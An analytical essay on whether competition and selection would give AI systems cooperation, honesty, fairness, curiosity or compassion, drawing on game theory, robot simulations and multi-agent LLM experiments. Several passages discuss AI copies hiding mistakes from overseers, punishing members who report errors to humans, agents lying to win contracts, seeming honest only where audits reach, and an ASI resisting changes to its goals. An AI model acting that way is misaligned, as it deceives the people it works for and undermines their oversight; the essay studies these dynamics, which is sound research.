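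This is a very clear case of data-independent behaviour. The networks had not been trained on any text, and reversing the inequality reversed the result. However, a robot with 33 connections has only a disposition to share food in one arena, which is far from a stable preference across many situations.

For AI systems, relatedness depends on what selection copies. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market that selected among prompts. A prompt that made its agent help the neighbours would have helped rival prompts, even though all the agents had identical weights. Copies of one model that work for competing companies may be in a similar position.

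Copies can also diverge. The cells of a human body start out with the same genes and cooperate closely, but sometimes a mutant cell multiplies at the expense of the rest, causing cancer. A large group of AI copies that learn, retrain or edit themselves would need some defence against copies that do the same. Hamilton's rule also doesn't imply that copies would be considerate towards outsiders. Copies might help one another by hiding each other's mistakes from the people in charge.

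### Why reciprocity is hard to start

Once cooperation is common, it can survive if the thresholds for repeated meetings and reputation are met. Those thresholds don't explain how cooperation begins, since a lone reciprocator among defectors has nobody to cooperate with.

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated pairs of robots that foraged and occasionally got stuck. A stuck robot broke free five times faster if its partner came over and waited. Robots evolved to help when paired with clones of themselves, but not when paired with unrelated robots. The researchers then gave the robots a memory of how often their partner had helped, but reciprocity did not evolve in any of ten runs of 2,000 generations with unrelated partners.

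The robots were capable of reciprocity and would have benefited from it. André and Nolfi bred an efficient reciprocator by rewarding conditional help directly, then added about one such robot per generation to other populations, and reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. The obstacle to evolving it was that at least 15 changes to the network separated a selfish robot from an efficient reciprocator, and the intermediate versions did badly. Some focused so much on their partner that they neglected to eat.

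A language model can adopt the whole strategy of reciprocity at once, because human writing is full of advice about returning favours. An agent that could plan might also work it out from the payoffs. So reciprocity might never appear in simple learners without such text, even if the payoffs alone would maintain it once it appeared. The text should matter less for good planners.

### Punishment, signals and readable code

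Refusing to help a defector is the mildest punishment, but if observers count every refusal as a defection, agents that punish lose their good reputation. Defectors then prosper again if agents protect their reputations by helping everyone. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, modelled the evolution of norms for judging others and found that selection favoured a simple one. An agent earns a good reputation by helping agents with a good reputation or refusing to help those with a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite.

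Harsher punishments deter defection if the expected fine exceeds what an agent gains by defecting. If doing a favour takes 1 unit of payoff from the giver and victims catch a quarter of defectors, the fine has to be more than 4 units. But somebody must do the work of catching and fining defectors, and each agent would prefer to leave that work to the others. Punishment can also enforce almost any rule. A group of AIs could punish members who cheat their partners, but it could also punish members who report the group's errors to humans.

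Signals can help an agent choose good partners before anything goes wrong. Anyone can promise to be reliable, so a promise alone conveys little. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals' signals stay honest because they handicap the sender, as a peacock's tail does. A signal stays honest if a dishonest sender would lose more than it gained by sending it. Suppose a contract brings a profit of 20, and the client demands a deposit of 100 that the agent forfeits if it fails. An agent that fails 1% of the time forfeits 1 on average and gains 19 overall. An agent that fails half the time forfeits 50 on average and loses 30 overall, so it doesn't apply for the contract.

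Software agents might also be able to read each other's code, which no animal can do. If two agents both run the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise defect", they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program, because any change would make its partner defect. Cooperation is then stable in a single meeting between agents that care only about their own payoff. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

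Requiring identical code is fragile, since an extra space in one program would prevent cooperation. Later researchers designed a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Despite the apparent circularity, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their code differs.

Today's agents are harder to read than these short programs. Nobody can prove much about what a network with billions of weights will do, and an agent might show one network and run another. Readable code would also make threats as credible as promises, so a program that others can see is unable to back down could demand nine tenths of every bargain.

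### The same game with different models

Language models now play these games often enough to test some of the theory. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, with instructions to maximise their own points. It then added arrangements that should make cooperation worthwhile. Repeated games, for example, had an 80% chance of another round. Agents could also hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or agree on contracts that attached payments to particular actions. In the game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a contract that made each defector pay 2 points to the other agent would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other did.

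The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defected. The last column shows the share after a simulation in which users moved to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users moved to better earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated meetings | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
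| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection favored high earnings in every row. It eliminated the little cooperation there was in the first row, but made cooperation nearly complete in three others. Selection for high earnings therefore has no fixed tendency for or against cooperation. The reasons in the models' outputs were mostly about their own payoffs, as expected from their instructions, and almost never included a dislike of unequal outcomes.

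Reputation worked worst, and it worked even less well when agents had extra information about past partners. In theory, it can sustain full cooperation as well as the other arrangements can. Earlier experiments suggest that people are, if anything, more generous when their reputation is at stake than in repeated dealings. So it isn't safe to assume that AI agents will respond to an incentive just because humans do.

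Cooperation is hard in large anonymous groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to write either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy. Agents could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Users tended to copy the choices of higher-earning users.

| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
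|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a shared good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

*Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.*

In the first game, the group's contributions double and everyone gets an equal share. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of what it gave, compared with about 3% in a group of 64. Public-spirited agents in small groups are also more likely to end up together and outperform groups of selfish ones.

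*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested different models under the same rules. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, who received twice that amount. No pair met twice, but donors could see how the receiver had treated its last partner, and how that partner had behaved before. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each model was run five times, for ten generations each time.

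Over the generations, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those running Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those running GPT-4o became less generous. Even the Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, they gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs that failed. Five runs is a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that reciprocity needs enough initial generosity.

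The researchers also let donors spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of a receiver's. This seemed to help Claude agents, which used the option in 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up much poorer. The value of punishment evidently depends on how well agents judge when to use it.

The selection rule was identical, so the results differed because of something about the models. Their training data may explain it, but they also differed in ability and post-training. The models may have known this kind of game from economics papers, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that one model's data may have contained more of these papers than another's. They also had no control group without selection, so part of the trend may come from a bias in how each model rewrites advice. Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against the claim that this selection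 pressure produces cooperation in every capable language model.

The harshness of the environment may also matter. Under the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, performance is best at a medium level of stress. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) looked for a similar pattern among 16 agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had to gather food on a grid. Agents used up some food each turn, and they could trade with or attack one another.

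| Food cost per turn | Trades | Attacks | Turns before the game ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 |

The number of trades peaks at intermediate costs, but it falls at the highest cost mostly because the agents died early. At that cost, they completed about four trades per 100 actions, compared with fewer than two at the lowest cost. The peak is based on a single run.

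In another run, food was easy to get and agents competed to reproduce. They made no attacks and spent resources to send eight messages, which Pasichnyk regards as costly signalling. That run also used a smaller grid and a different version of the game, so the cause of this behaviour is uncertain. Values did not evolve in any of these runs, because strategies didn't pass from one game to the next. Pasichnyk calls the model's training data a kind of "genetic memory", meaning that the social behaviour came from human text.

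### When lying pays

Deception is a form of defection, and it is advantageous under similar conditions. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and chose between the agents based only on their statements. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the profiles, counted the lies. After one session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. The results below are for agents that had no instructions about deception.

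| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with at least one lie | Turns containing deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% | 54% to 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 52% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 40% to 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% | 44% to 56% |

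All six models lied more after revising their instructions. But they already lied in at least 84% of sessions before any revision, so competition in the arena didn't create the lying. Human sales talk is a likely source. Contracts also increased far more than lying did, which suggests that the agents improved their pitches in other ways too.

The experiment by Ying and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a rare alternative can't displace once everybody uses it. Each agent revised itself once, and as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, no selection acted on a population.

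They also report that deceptive strategies transfer better to new scenarios. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won every contract after guidance towards deception and 67% after guidance towards honesty. Agents that had not revised their instructions won 11% to 22%. However, Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session under honest guidance, compared with fewer than four when they revised their instructions without guidance. The comparison is therefore partly between two styles of deception.

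The client in this arena never discovered a lie, and the bidders had no reputation to lose. Suppose instead that an honest bidder wins 30% of contracts and a liar wins 50%, and that after each bid there is a 90% chance of another. The honest bidder wins three contracts on average. If clients expose half of the lies that fool them and never hire the liar again, the liar wins about 1.5. If they expose only a tenth, the liar wins about 3.4. The honest bidder wins more contracts than the liar if clients expose more than about 15% of those lies.

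Selection should therefore favour honesty about delivery dates, prices and anything else that a partner will soon find out. It gives much less support to honesty about an agent's motives, or about the quality of advice that nobody can check. An agent shaped by this selection would be honest mainly where auditors could check its claims, so it might look entirely trustworthy to them.

### Fair shares and bargaining power

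Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of 10 units, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder that cares only about its payoff from that one game should accept an offer of 1. But if proposers can learn that a responder rejects low offers, they have a reason to offer it more. Suppose they offer 4 to a responder they know to be stubborn and 1 to everyone else. The stubborn responder then earns more on average than one that accepts any offer if over a quarter of proposers know its record, so selection could favour an apparent sense of fairness.

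Equal division is also stable between equals. In a simple bargaining game, two agents each demand a share of a prize, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. When everyone demands half, an agent that demands more gets nothing and one that demands less gets less. But a population in which half the agents demand one third and half demand two thirds is stable too. Both types earn an average of one third of the prize, and a newcomer that demanded half would earn only a quarter. Selection does not correct this pattern, even though it wastes a third of the total value.

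When agents differ in strength, their bargains will tend to reflect the difference. Two AIs with conflicting goals might agree to build a joint successor that would pursue both goals. If one AI had 99% of the bargaining power, the successor might devote 99% of its effort to that AI's goal. Both could still prefer this to a fight, though few people would call it fair.

In some experiments, language models behave as if they cared about fairness. Vallinder and Hughes mention an early OpenAI model that, like human players, nearly always accepted offers of at least half the money and nearly always refused offers of a tenth or less. Its training text included a great deal about people who resent bad offers, so its refusals don't show that incentives alone would produce such behavior. The theory supports a forecast that AIs will develop reputations for toughness and that equals will split equally,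 but not that AIs will want others to have a fair share.

### Could competition produce recognisable values?

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more hopefully that competition gave humans love, friendship and a sense of justice, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who don't. Millidge was replying to the fear, illustrated by Scott Alexander's story of the artistic rats, that competition eliminates everything except growth.

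Millidge traces particular values to the problems they help solve. Affection and friendship help an animal find allies. Anger makes it punish cheats, and envy makes it resist others who are becoming too powerful. Human cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as charity, duty and honour, which people can teach to children and strangers. Liberalism spread partly because it let people who disagreed work together. A society of AIs would face many of the same problems and might arrive at similar solutions.

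The argument depends on six conditions, and Millidge doubts that AIs will meet them all.

| Condition | Why it matters | AGI | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar power | Others can resist an agent that cheats | Plausible among rival companies' systems | Doubtful if one system pulls far ahead |
| Gains from trade | Working together must produce more than fighting | Likely, since systems will have different tools, data and owners | Uncertain, since an ASI may be able to make whatever it lacks |
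| Defection that others can police | Norms against cheating need something to prevent | Likely | Uncertain, since monitoring may become perfect or useless |
| Memory and reputation | Past conduct affects later dealings | Good memory, but identities are easy to change | The same, unless agents can verify identities |
| Communication | Agents have to negotiate and warn one another | Met | Met, perhaps by exchanging internal states directly |
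| Limited computation | Agents need general rules because they can't work out every case | Met | Partly met |

Whether these values arise depends mostly on how power is distributed among the systems. Millidge expects coalitions to matter when even the strongest system is weaker than all the others combined. They would stop mattering if one system became a singleton. Coalitions would probably still work among AGIs at about the level of a typical person, unless one of them controlled far more computing power than the rest.

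Even with excellent memories, AIs can't fully rely on reputation. An agent could escape a bad record by taking a new name, or might behave differently after an update despite a good record. Partners would need to know which neural network they were dealing with and whether it had changed. With current systems, the company that runs the agent may be the only party with a lasting reputation.

Monitoring could remove the need for some values. Millidge notes that if agents could read one another's thoughts and prevent every betrayal, they would have no use for loyalty or indignation. Greater computing power could also make some rules unnecessary. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate the consequences of each theft. An ASI might be able to, and then it would not need the rule. It could not calculate consequences perfectly when dealing with other ASIs, which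 would be as complicated as itself, but it might when dealing with people. The strongest agents could then follow rules of conduct with one another but not with everyone else.

### Allies and friends

Some people who discussed the talk accepted that AIs would cooperate but denied that this would preserve what matters about human friendship. One critic argued that a real friend values the other person as an end. In the critic's view, someone who has calculated that a friendship benefits them will betray the friend as soon as betrayal becomes worthwhile, and someone who maintains the friendship out of useful habit may only take a little longer to think of betrayal. People drop useful habits easily. For example, a child who always asks their parents for lifts stops asking once they can drive.

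Others doubted that evolution had to produce anything like human drives. Crabs and mice both walk, but on very different legs, and minds could differ as much in how they solve the problem of cooperation. An AI that can copy itself may have less use for friends than for more computers. Millidge's examples of affection in pets show that these drives extend beyond humans, but mammals share a long evolutionary history and similar brains, so they are hardly independent cases.

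A further objection is that AIs might cooperate closely with one another and leave humans out. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world that contained only companies would have nobody in it to benefit. Humans have learned to cooperate with one another while treating many other species very badly. Suppose helping a person uses 1 unit of an AI's resources, and the person can help the AI in return. If that return is worth 3 units to the AI, it has a reason to keep helping when the chance of meeting again exceeds one third. If the return is worth only 0.5 units, the chance would have to exceed 2, which is impossible.

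Millidge replied that competition can produce good values, and did so in human evolution, but that it does not always do so and the result depends on the circumstances. Millidge still thinks that many different starting points may lead to cooperation, but conceded that this cooperation might not include humans or take the form of values we would call good. This position is reasonable, and considerably weaker than the hope that competition will make AIs kind.

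### What selection can see

Conditional cooperation, as a behaviour, is one of the safer forecasts about advanced AI. Agents will probably help close copies, keep agreements with partners they expect to meet again, and behave better when others can check their record. The evidence for helping copies is strongest because it includes networks that were never trained on text. A capable agent could learn reciprocity from human text or work it out for itself, and the payoffs would then sustain it. The same theory predicts defection in large anonymous groups and in one-off dealings that nobody can verify.

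The case for cooperation as a terminal value is much weaker. When betrayal is profitable and safe, an agent that cares about its partners does worse than one that cooperates only to keep their future business. Suppose each honest deal earns 2, and one deal in a hundred offers an undetectable betrayal worth an extra 20. The second agent averages 2.2 per deal, 10% more than an agent that would never betray anyone.

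The loyal agent can make up the difference only if partners recognise its loyalty in advance and bring it at least 10% more business. Human emotions may have evolved partly to make loyalty recognisable, since a blush or a burst of anger is hard to fake. AIs that could inspect one another's networks might recognise loyalty more reliably, which would give Bostrom's agent a reason to rewrite its own goals so that others will trust it. If inspection stays unreliable, agents that only appear loyal would get the same business and also profit from betrayal. Even reliable inspection would favour only the kind of loyalty that partners look for, and an AI choosing a partner has no obvious reason to look for loyalty to anyone but itself.

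## Curiosity and play

Even an agent too powerful to meet Millidge's conditions for cooperative values has to find things out. It can exploit, by doing what has worked best so far, or explore, by trying something whose result it can't predict. Exploring often gives worse results at first, but an agent that never explores may never find something better.

Suppose one lever always pays 6. A new lever has a 30% chance of always paying 10, and otherwise never pays. It pays 3 on average, so an agent with one pull left should ignore it. An agent with more pulls can try the new lever once and then use whichever is better. Over *n* pulls, this plan earns 7.2*n* − 4.2 on average, compared with 6*n* for staying with the old lever. The trial is worthwhile if at least four pulls remain, and with 100 pulls its expected gain, called the value of information, is about 116.

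In machine learning, curiosity usually means an extra reward for exploring. It is a form of intrinsic motivation, in which an activity is rewarding in itself. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) compare several versions in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*.

| What earns the reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Novelty: meeting something the agent has rarely met | The agent ends up visiting everything equally often, and learning stops |
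| Surprise: making a wrong prediction | The agent can watch television static forever, because it is never predictable |
| Information gain: changing its beliefs | The agent knows the gain only after doing the work |
| Learning progress: getting better at a task | The result depends on which task measures the progress |
| Compression progress: finding a shorter description of its data | The agent knows the gain only after doing the work |

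With 100 pulls left, a curious agent that wanted only information and a calculating agent that explored only to earn more would both try the new lever. On the last pull, only the curious agent would try it. The lever would still provide 0.88 bits of information on average, but the calculating agent would have no later pulls in which to use that information.

### Searching for the best rewards

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an agent should find rewarding if evolution designed its rewards. Their agents learned from an internal reward function *r*, while the researchers judged each agent's whole life by a separate measure of fitness, *F*. They looked for

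*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)]

where *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *r*, and E is the average over many environments. The best function, *r*\*, is the one whose learners end up fittest.

The first experiment put an agent in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. Some agents lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. Others lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

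The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. For comparison, they found the best function that rewarded only eating.

| Agent's situation | Food throughout: best rewards | Food throughout: eating only | Late food: best rewards | Late food: eating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
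| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward functions rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. When food came late, opening an empty box still earned a penalty, but a smaller one than the other hungry states. That was enough to make the agent "play" with the boxes for 10,000 steps, so it already knew the way to them when the food appeared. It also learned to run back and forth between the boxes, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one. Too much play was harmful, however. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

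The second experiment had three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only when they were on the same square, and it planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information. It therefore kept expecting worms where it had eaten before.

Here agents received rewards for eating and for doing something they had not done recently. The second reward was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Each agent lived for 10,000 steps.

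| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for what fitness measured did worse than one given no reward, because it got stuck where it wrongly expected food. The best reward function gave most of its weight to variety, which kept the agent searching.

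Singh and colleagues explain that such rewards compensate for an agent's limits. In the first experiment, the agent's life was too short for it to learn the best behaviour from meals alone. In the second, the agent had a faulty model of the world. Without those limits, rewarding fitness directly would have been enough. Counting moves in the worm grid supports this explanation. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked, and planned accordingly, could eat about 1,150 worms, nearly three times as many as the curious agent.

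None of these agents learned from text, so human writing can't explain what they found rewarding. But the researchers influenced the outcome by including the reward for variety, which they expected to help, and by choosing the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. The search also included the fitness-based reward function, so the best function could not do worse than that one. The experiments show that selection can favour intrinsic rewards in limited agents, but not that it would produce curiosity from nothing or favour it in most environments.

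### Learning what is worth learning

Researchers have recently asked how a system that trains itself could choose its own tasks. Information gain and compression progress measure what an agent has already learned, but such a system has to choose tasks before it learns from them. It could learn to predict its own progress, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that this is difficult. The progress it can expect from a subject keeps changing, because the subject becomes boring once the system has mastered it. Measuring how much the system learns from a task may also require a full round of training.

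Under certain assumptions about how data arise, the chance of another breakthrough provably falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments with three simple kinds of computer program matched this result. A learner in such a world therefore has a reason to drop a subject that has stopped yielding progress, which is roughly what boredom makes people do. This reason comes from the structure of the data, not from human writing about boredom. But an agent could act on it without finding repetition unpleasant.

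Another method, OMNI, uses a language model to pick tasks that look interesting. This works in practice, but the model learned what counts as interesting from human writing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that this standard will always suit an AI, since a machine may learn nothing from a task that teaches a person something new.

### The case for near-universal curiosity

A mind can't always foresee which knowledge will be useful. Someone who digs up an odd patch of soil for no particular reason may find buried treasure that a person who investigated only what seemed useful would miss. Any mind that has to cope with an unfamiliar world would therefore benefit from wanting to know things for their own sake. On this view, evolution gave animals curiosity for that reason, training would give it to AI, and a superintelligence that lacked it would add it to itself.

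Animals seem to want knowledge for its own sake. Singh and colleagues describe studies in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach them. Monkeys worked for the chance to look out of a window. Animals' interest in exploring lasted after the food stopped coming, which suggests they hadn't merely learned that exploring leads to food. Children also explore too soon after birth to have learned that it brings rewards.

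This is good evidence about animals. But as with affection, related species aren't independent cases, and minds without animals' limits might solve the problem differently.

### Exploring without a taste for it

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares accepts that an effective AI must investigate surprises but denies that it must enjoy doing so or value knowledge for its own sake. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop this objection in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the argument for universal curiosity offers a false choice between delighting in discovery and having no interest in learning. A planner can instead estimate the value of information, as the agent with the two levers did.

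This reply still holds in the buried treasure case. A planner could notice that people who investigated odd things sometimes found something valuable, and set aside time to do the same. It might always investigate strange squawking from the bathroom but check discoloured soil only when doing so took little time or effort. It could also correct mistakes people make when they follow their curiosity. For centuries people were satisfied with the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, and students today often find the far more useful physics of lightning dull.

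A planner that already explores when exploring is useful would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a pill that makes you enjoy opening car doors. You already open them when you need to get in, and the pill might leave you opening and closing the door all day. They also imagine an AI whose only goal is to make titanium cubes. It would evaluate any new goal by that one, so it would refuse to start pursuing happiness if that meant making fewer cubes.

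Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that finding the best way to explore takes exponentially more computation the further ahead an agent looks. Like the frame problem, this forces every real agent to use shortcuts, such as a reward for novelty. But an agent can use a shortcut as a heuristic and drop it when it finds something better, so the need for shortcuts is a reason to expect agents to follow rules for exploring rather than to value exploring for its own sake.

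One reader of Soares's post raised the better objection that even if a superintelligence can explore because its plans call for it, it first has to become that capable. During training, a curiosity drive lets a system improve through free play when other rewards are rare. Developers might add the drive for that purpose, and the agent might keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that language models may turn some useful strategies into terminal values, as humans did, but they expect any resulting drive to differ from human curiosity.

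### Kittens and copies

Play poses the same problem as curiosity. A kitten stalking a toy is learning to hunt before its life depends on it. As another reader of Soares's post points out, every kitten has to learn from scratch because nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into it. A robot cat could receive a trained network on its first day and adjust to its new body within seconds.

The same reader lists conditions under which curiosity is useful. The world must contain surprises but be stable enough that some of what the agent learns stays true. The agent must remember what it finds, be able to use it, and last long enough to make up for what it lost by exploring. AI systems can meet these conditions as a group even if no individual does. Suppose 100 copies face separate lever problems like the earlier one, and the new levers all give the same reward. One copy can try its new lever and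 report the result, so the other 99 don't need to experiment.

A large group could explore even if its members showed no curiosity. Each copy might commit to one theory of how the world works and act on it until the copy succeeded or was destroyed. If the group considered a theory 30% likely, about 30 copies in 100 would adopt it. The group would explore efficiently even though each member looked fanatical. Selection on the group would then favour varied commitments and good communication, but might do little to favour curiosity in its members.

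### A million zeros and a secret key

A drive that works well in a limited agent can also fail when the agent becomes more capable. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) proposed rewarding agents for compression progress:

reward = bits needed to store past observations before learning − bits needed after learning

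An agent would gain nothing by sitting in the dark, where its observations would already be easy to compress, or by watching static, which it could never compress. It would gain a great deal by discovering the law of gravity, since one short formula describes how countless apples fall. Schmidhuber argues that art and music are by-products of the same drive. A new song is interesting while a listener is still discovering its patterns, and becomes boring once they are familiar.

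Schmidhuber presented the idea again at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that his proposal focused on the change in the number of bits, not the number itself. By Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber recommended gains in compression as the goal to give an AI because this goal would lead it to do science and create art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI would gain far more compression from a machine that encrypts a very regular stream of data and then reveals the key.

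Rewarding progress instead of surprise protects an agent from static, but the agent can still earn reward without learning anything about the world outside the machine. Suppose the machine encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like static and takes a million bits to store. With the key, the agent can replace it with a note of a few hundred bits, such as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key". That counts as over 999,000 bits of progress, and the agent can repeat the trick indefinitely with new keys.

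An agent that can't build such a machine may find science the best available source of compression. Its goal is the same as that of an agent that can build one, but its options are different. Yudkowsky's 2016 talk for MIRI, *AI Alignment*, illustrates the general point with a robot that wants a cauldron to be full. The goal is harmless if the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, but if it can also keep pouring, it may flood the workshop to be slightly more certain that the cauldron is full.

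Yudkowsky's example refutes compression progress as an AI's only goal. It is a weaker objection to curiosity as one motive among several, and Schmidhuber's design allows external rewards alongside the internal one. Competition would also select against agents that spent their resources on encrypted zeros, just as the agents that opened boxes without stopping to eat had lower fitness. But a singleton would have no competitors, so nothing external would correct the habit.

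### From AGI to ASI

An AGI would probably have some of the limits that made intrinsic rewards useful to Singh's agents. It would often have to act on incomplete information, and its model of the world would contain errors. Developers who wanted it to learn without constant supervision would have reason to reward exploration, so it could plausibly acquire a taste for novelty or learning. But it could share discoveries with its copies, which would weaken the pressure towards such tastes, especially towards a taste for play.

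An ASI would also explore, but it could estimate the value of information much better and would have less need for a separate curiosity drive. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that started with such a drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation, unless it preferred to keep the drive. If the ASI valued discovery for its own sake, it would resist the replacement for the same reason that the cube-maker refuses happiness. Its curiosity would then be left over from an earlier stage, and whether it had any could depend on training data or design choices.

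Curiosity left over from an AI's training might not benefit people. Soares notes that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity, even for an AI that finds them interesting.

An AI that didn't value novelty for its own sake would explore less as it had less left to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe, never repeating one. Once further improvements became negligible, it would keep making the best cheesecake it had found until the end of time.

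## Compassion and impartial morality

People feel compassion even for beings that can neither help nor harm them. Such compassion doesn't help an agent learn, as curiosity can, or bring it partners, as cooperation can, so selection should remove it if acting on it takes any effort. In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) illustrates such compassion with Britain's blood service, which drew on more than a million unpaid donors a year. Donors never learned who received their blood and got no better treatment in return. When Richard Titmuss asked thousands of them why they had first given blood, fewer than 2% mentioned anything like self-interest.

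This compassion might be a by-product of feelings that selection favoured for other reasons, or people might reach it by reasoning. An AI may not share the particular history that produced such a by-product, but a good argument for compassion should be available to any mind that can follow it.

### Care that spills over

Human infants need years of care, so selection favoured adults who found it hard to ignore a crying baby. It also favoured concern for relatives and for partners who returned help. Our ancestors could not test who was related to them, so they responded to cues such as crying, large eyes and familiar faces. Strangers and puppies have some of these cues, so they can evoke concern too.

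Suppose a parent hears 100 infants cry, 95 of them relatives. Helping an infant takes 1 unit of effort, and ignoring a relative loses 50 units. A stricter parent who never helps strangers saves 5 units, but if this parent also mistakes one relative for a stranger, they end up 44 units worse off than a parent who helps every infant. Selection then favours the parent who helps everyone. If only five of the infants were relatives, strictness would save 95 units and, at the same error rate, lose about 3. Indiscriminate kindness can therefore evolve in small groups of relatives and persist for a while after people move to cities.

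An AI would lack much of this history.

| Human history | Effect on compassion | An AI's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Infants are helpless for years | Adults respond to almost any sign of distress | A new copy can work at once |
| Nobody can be sure who is kin | Care reaches some strangers | A digital signature can identify copies almost perfectly |
| Everyone can feel pain, cold and hunger | People know from experience what others suffer | It has no such body, and perhaps no feelings |
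| Genes change slowly | Feelings outlast the conditions that favoured them | Retraining can remove a tendency within weeks |

A different evolutionary history would also have given humans different feelings. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) imagines humans who had evolved more like social insects. They might be devoted to their community and value their own survival only as far as it helped others. Copies of an AI resemble social insects more than humans do, so they might be devoted to one another and indifferent to outsiders.

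### Putting oneself in another's place

Compassion might arise even in agents that have no infants or relatives. An agent that deals with others has to predict what they will do, and it can do this with little computation by working out what it would do in their position. If the same part of its network represented both its own plan failing and another agent's plan failing, then whatever made it avoid the first might also make it avoid the second. Concern for others would then spread as a side effect of selection for the ability to predict them.

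Some evidence from people supports this. Singer cites studies in which children who were better at taking another person's role were also more generous. However, a few studies found no link between reasoning ability and moral level, or between moral level and altruistic actions.

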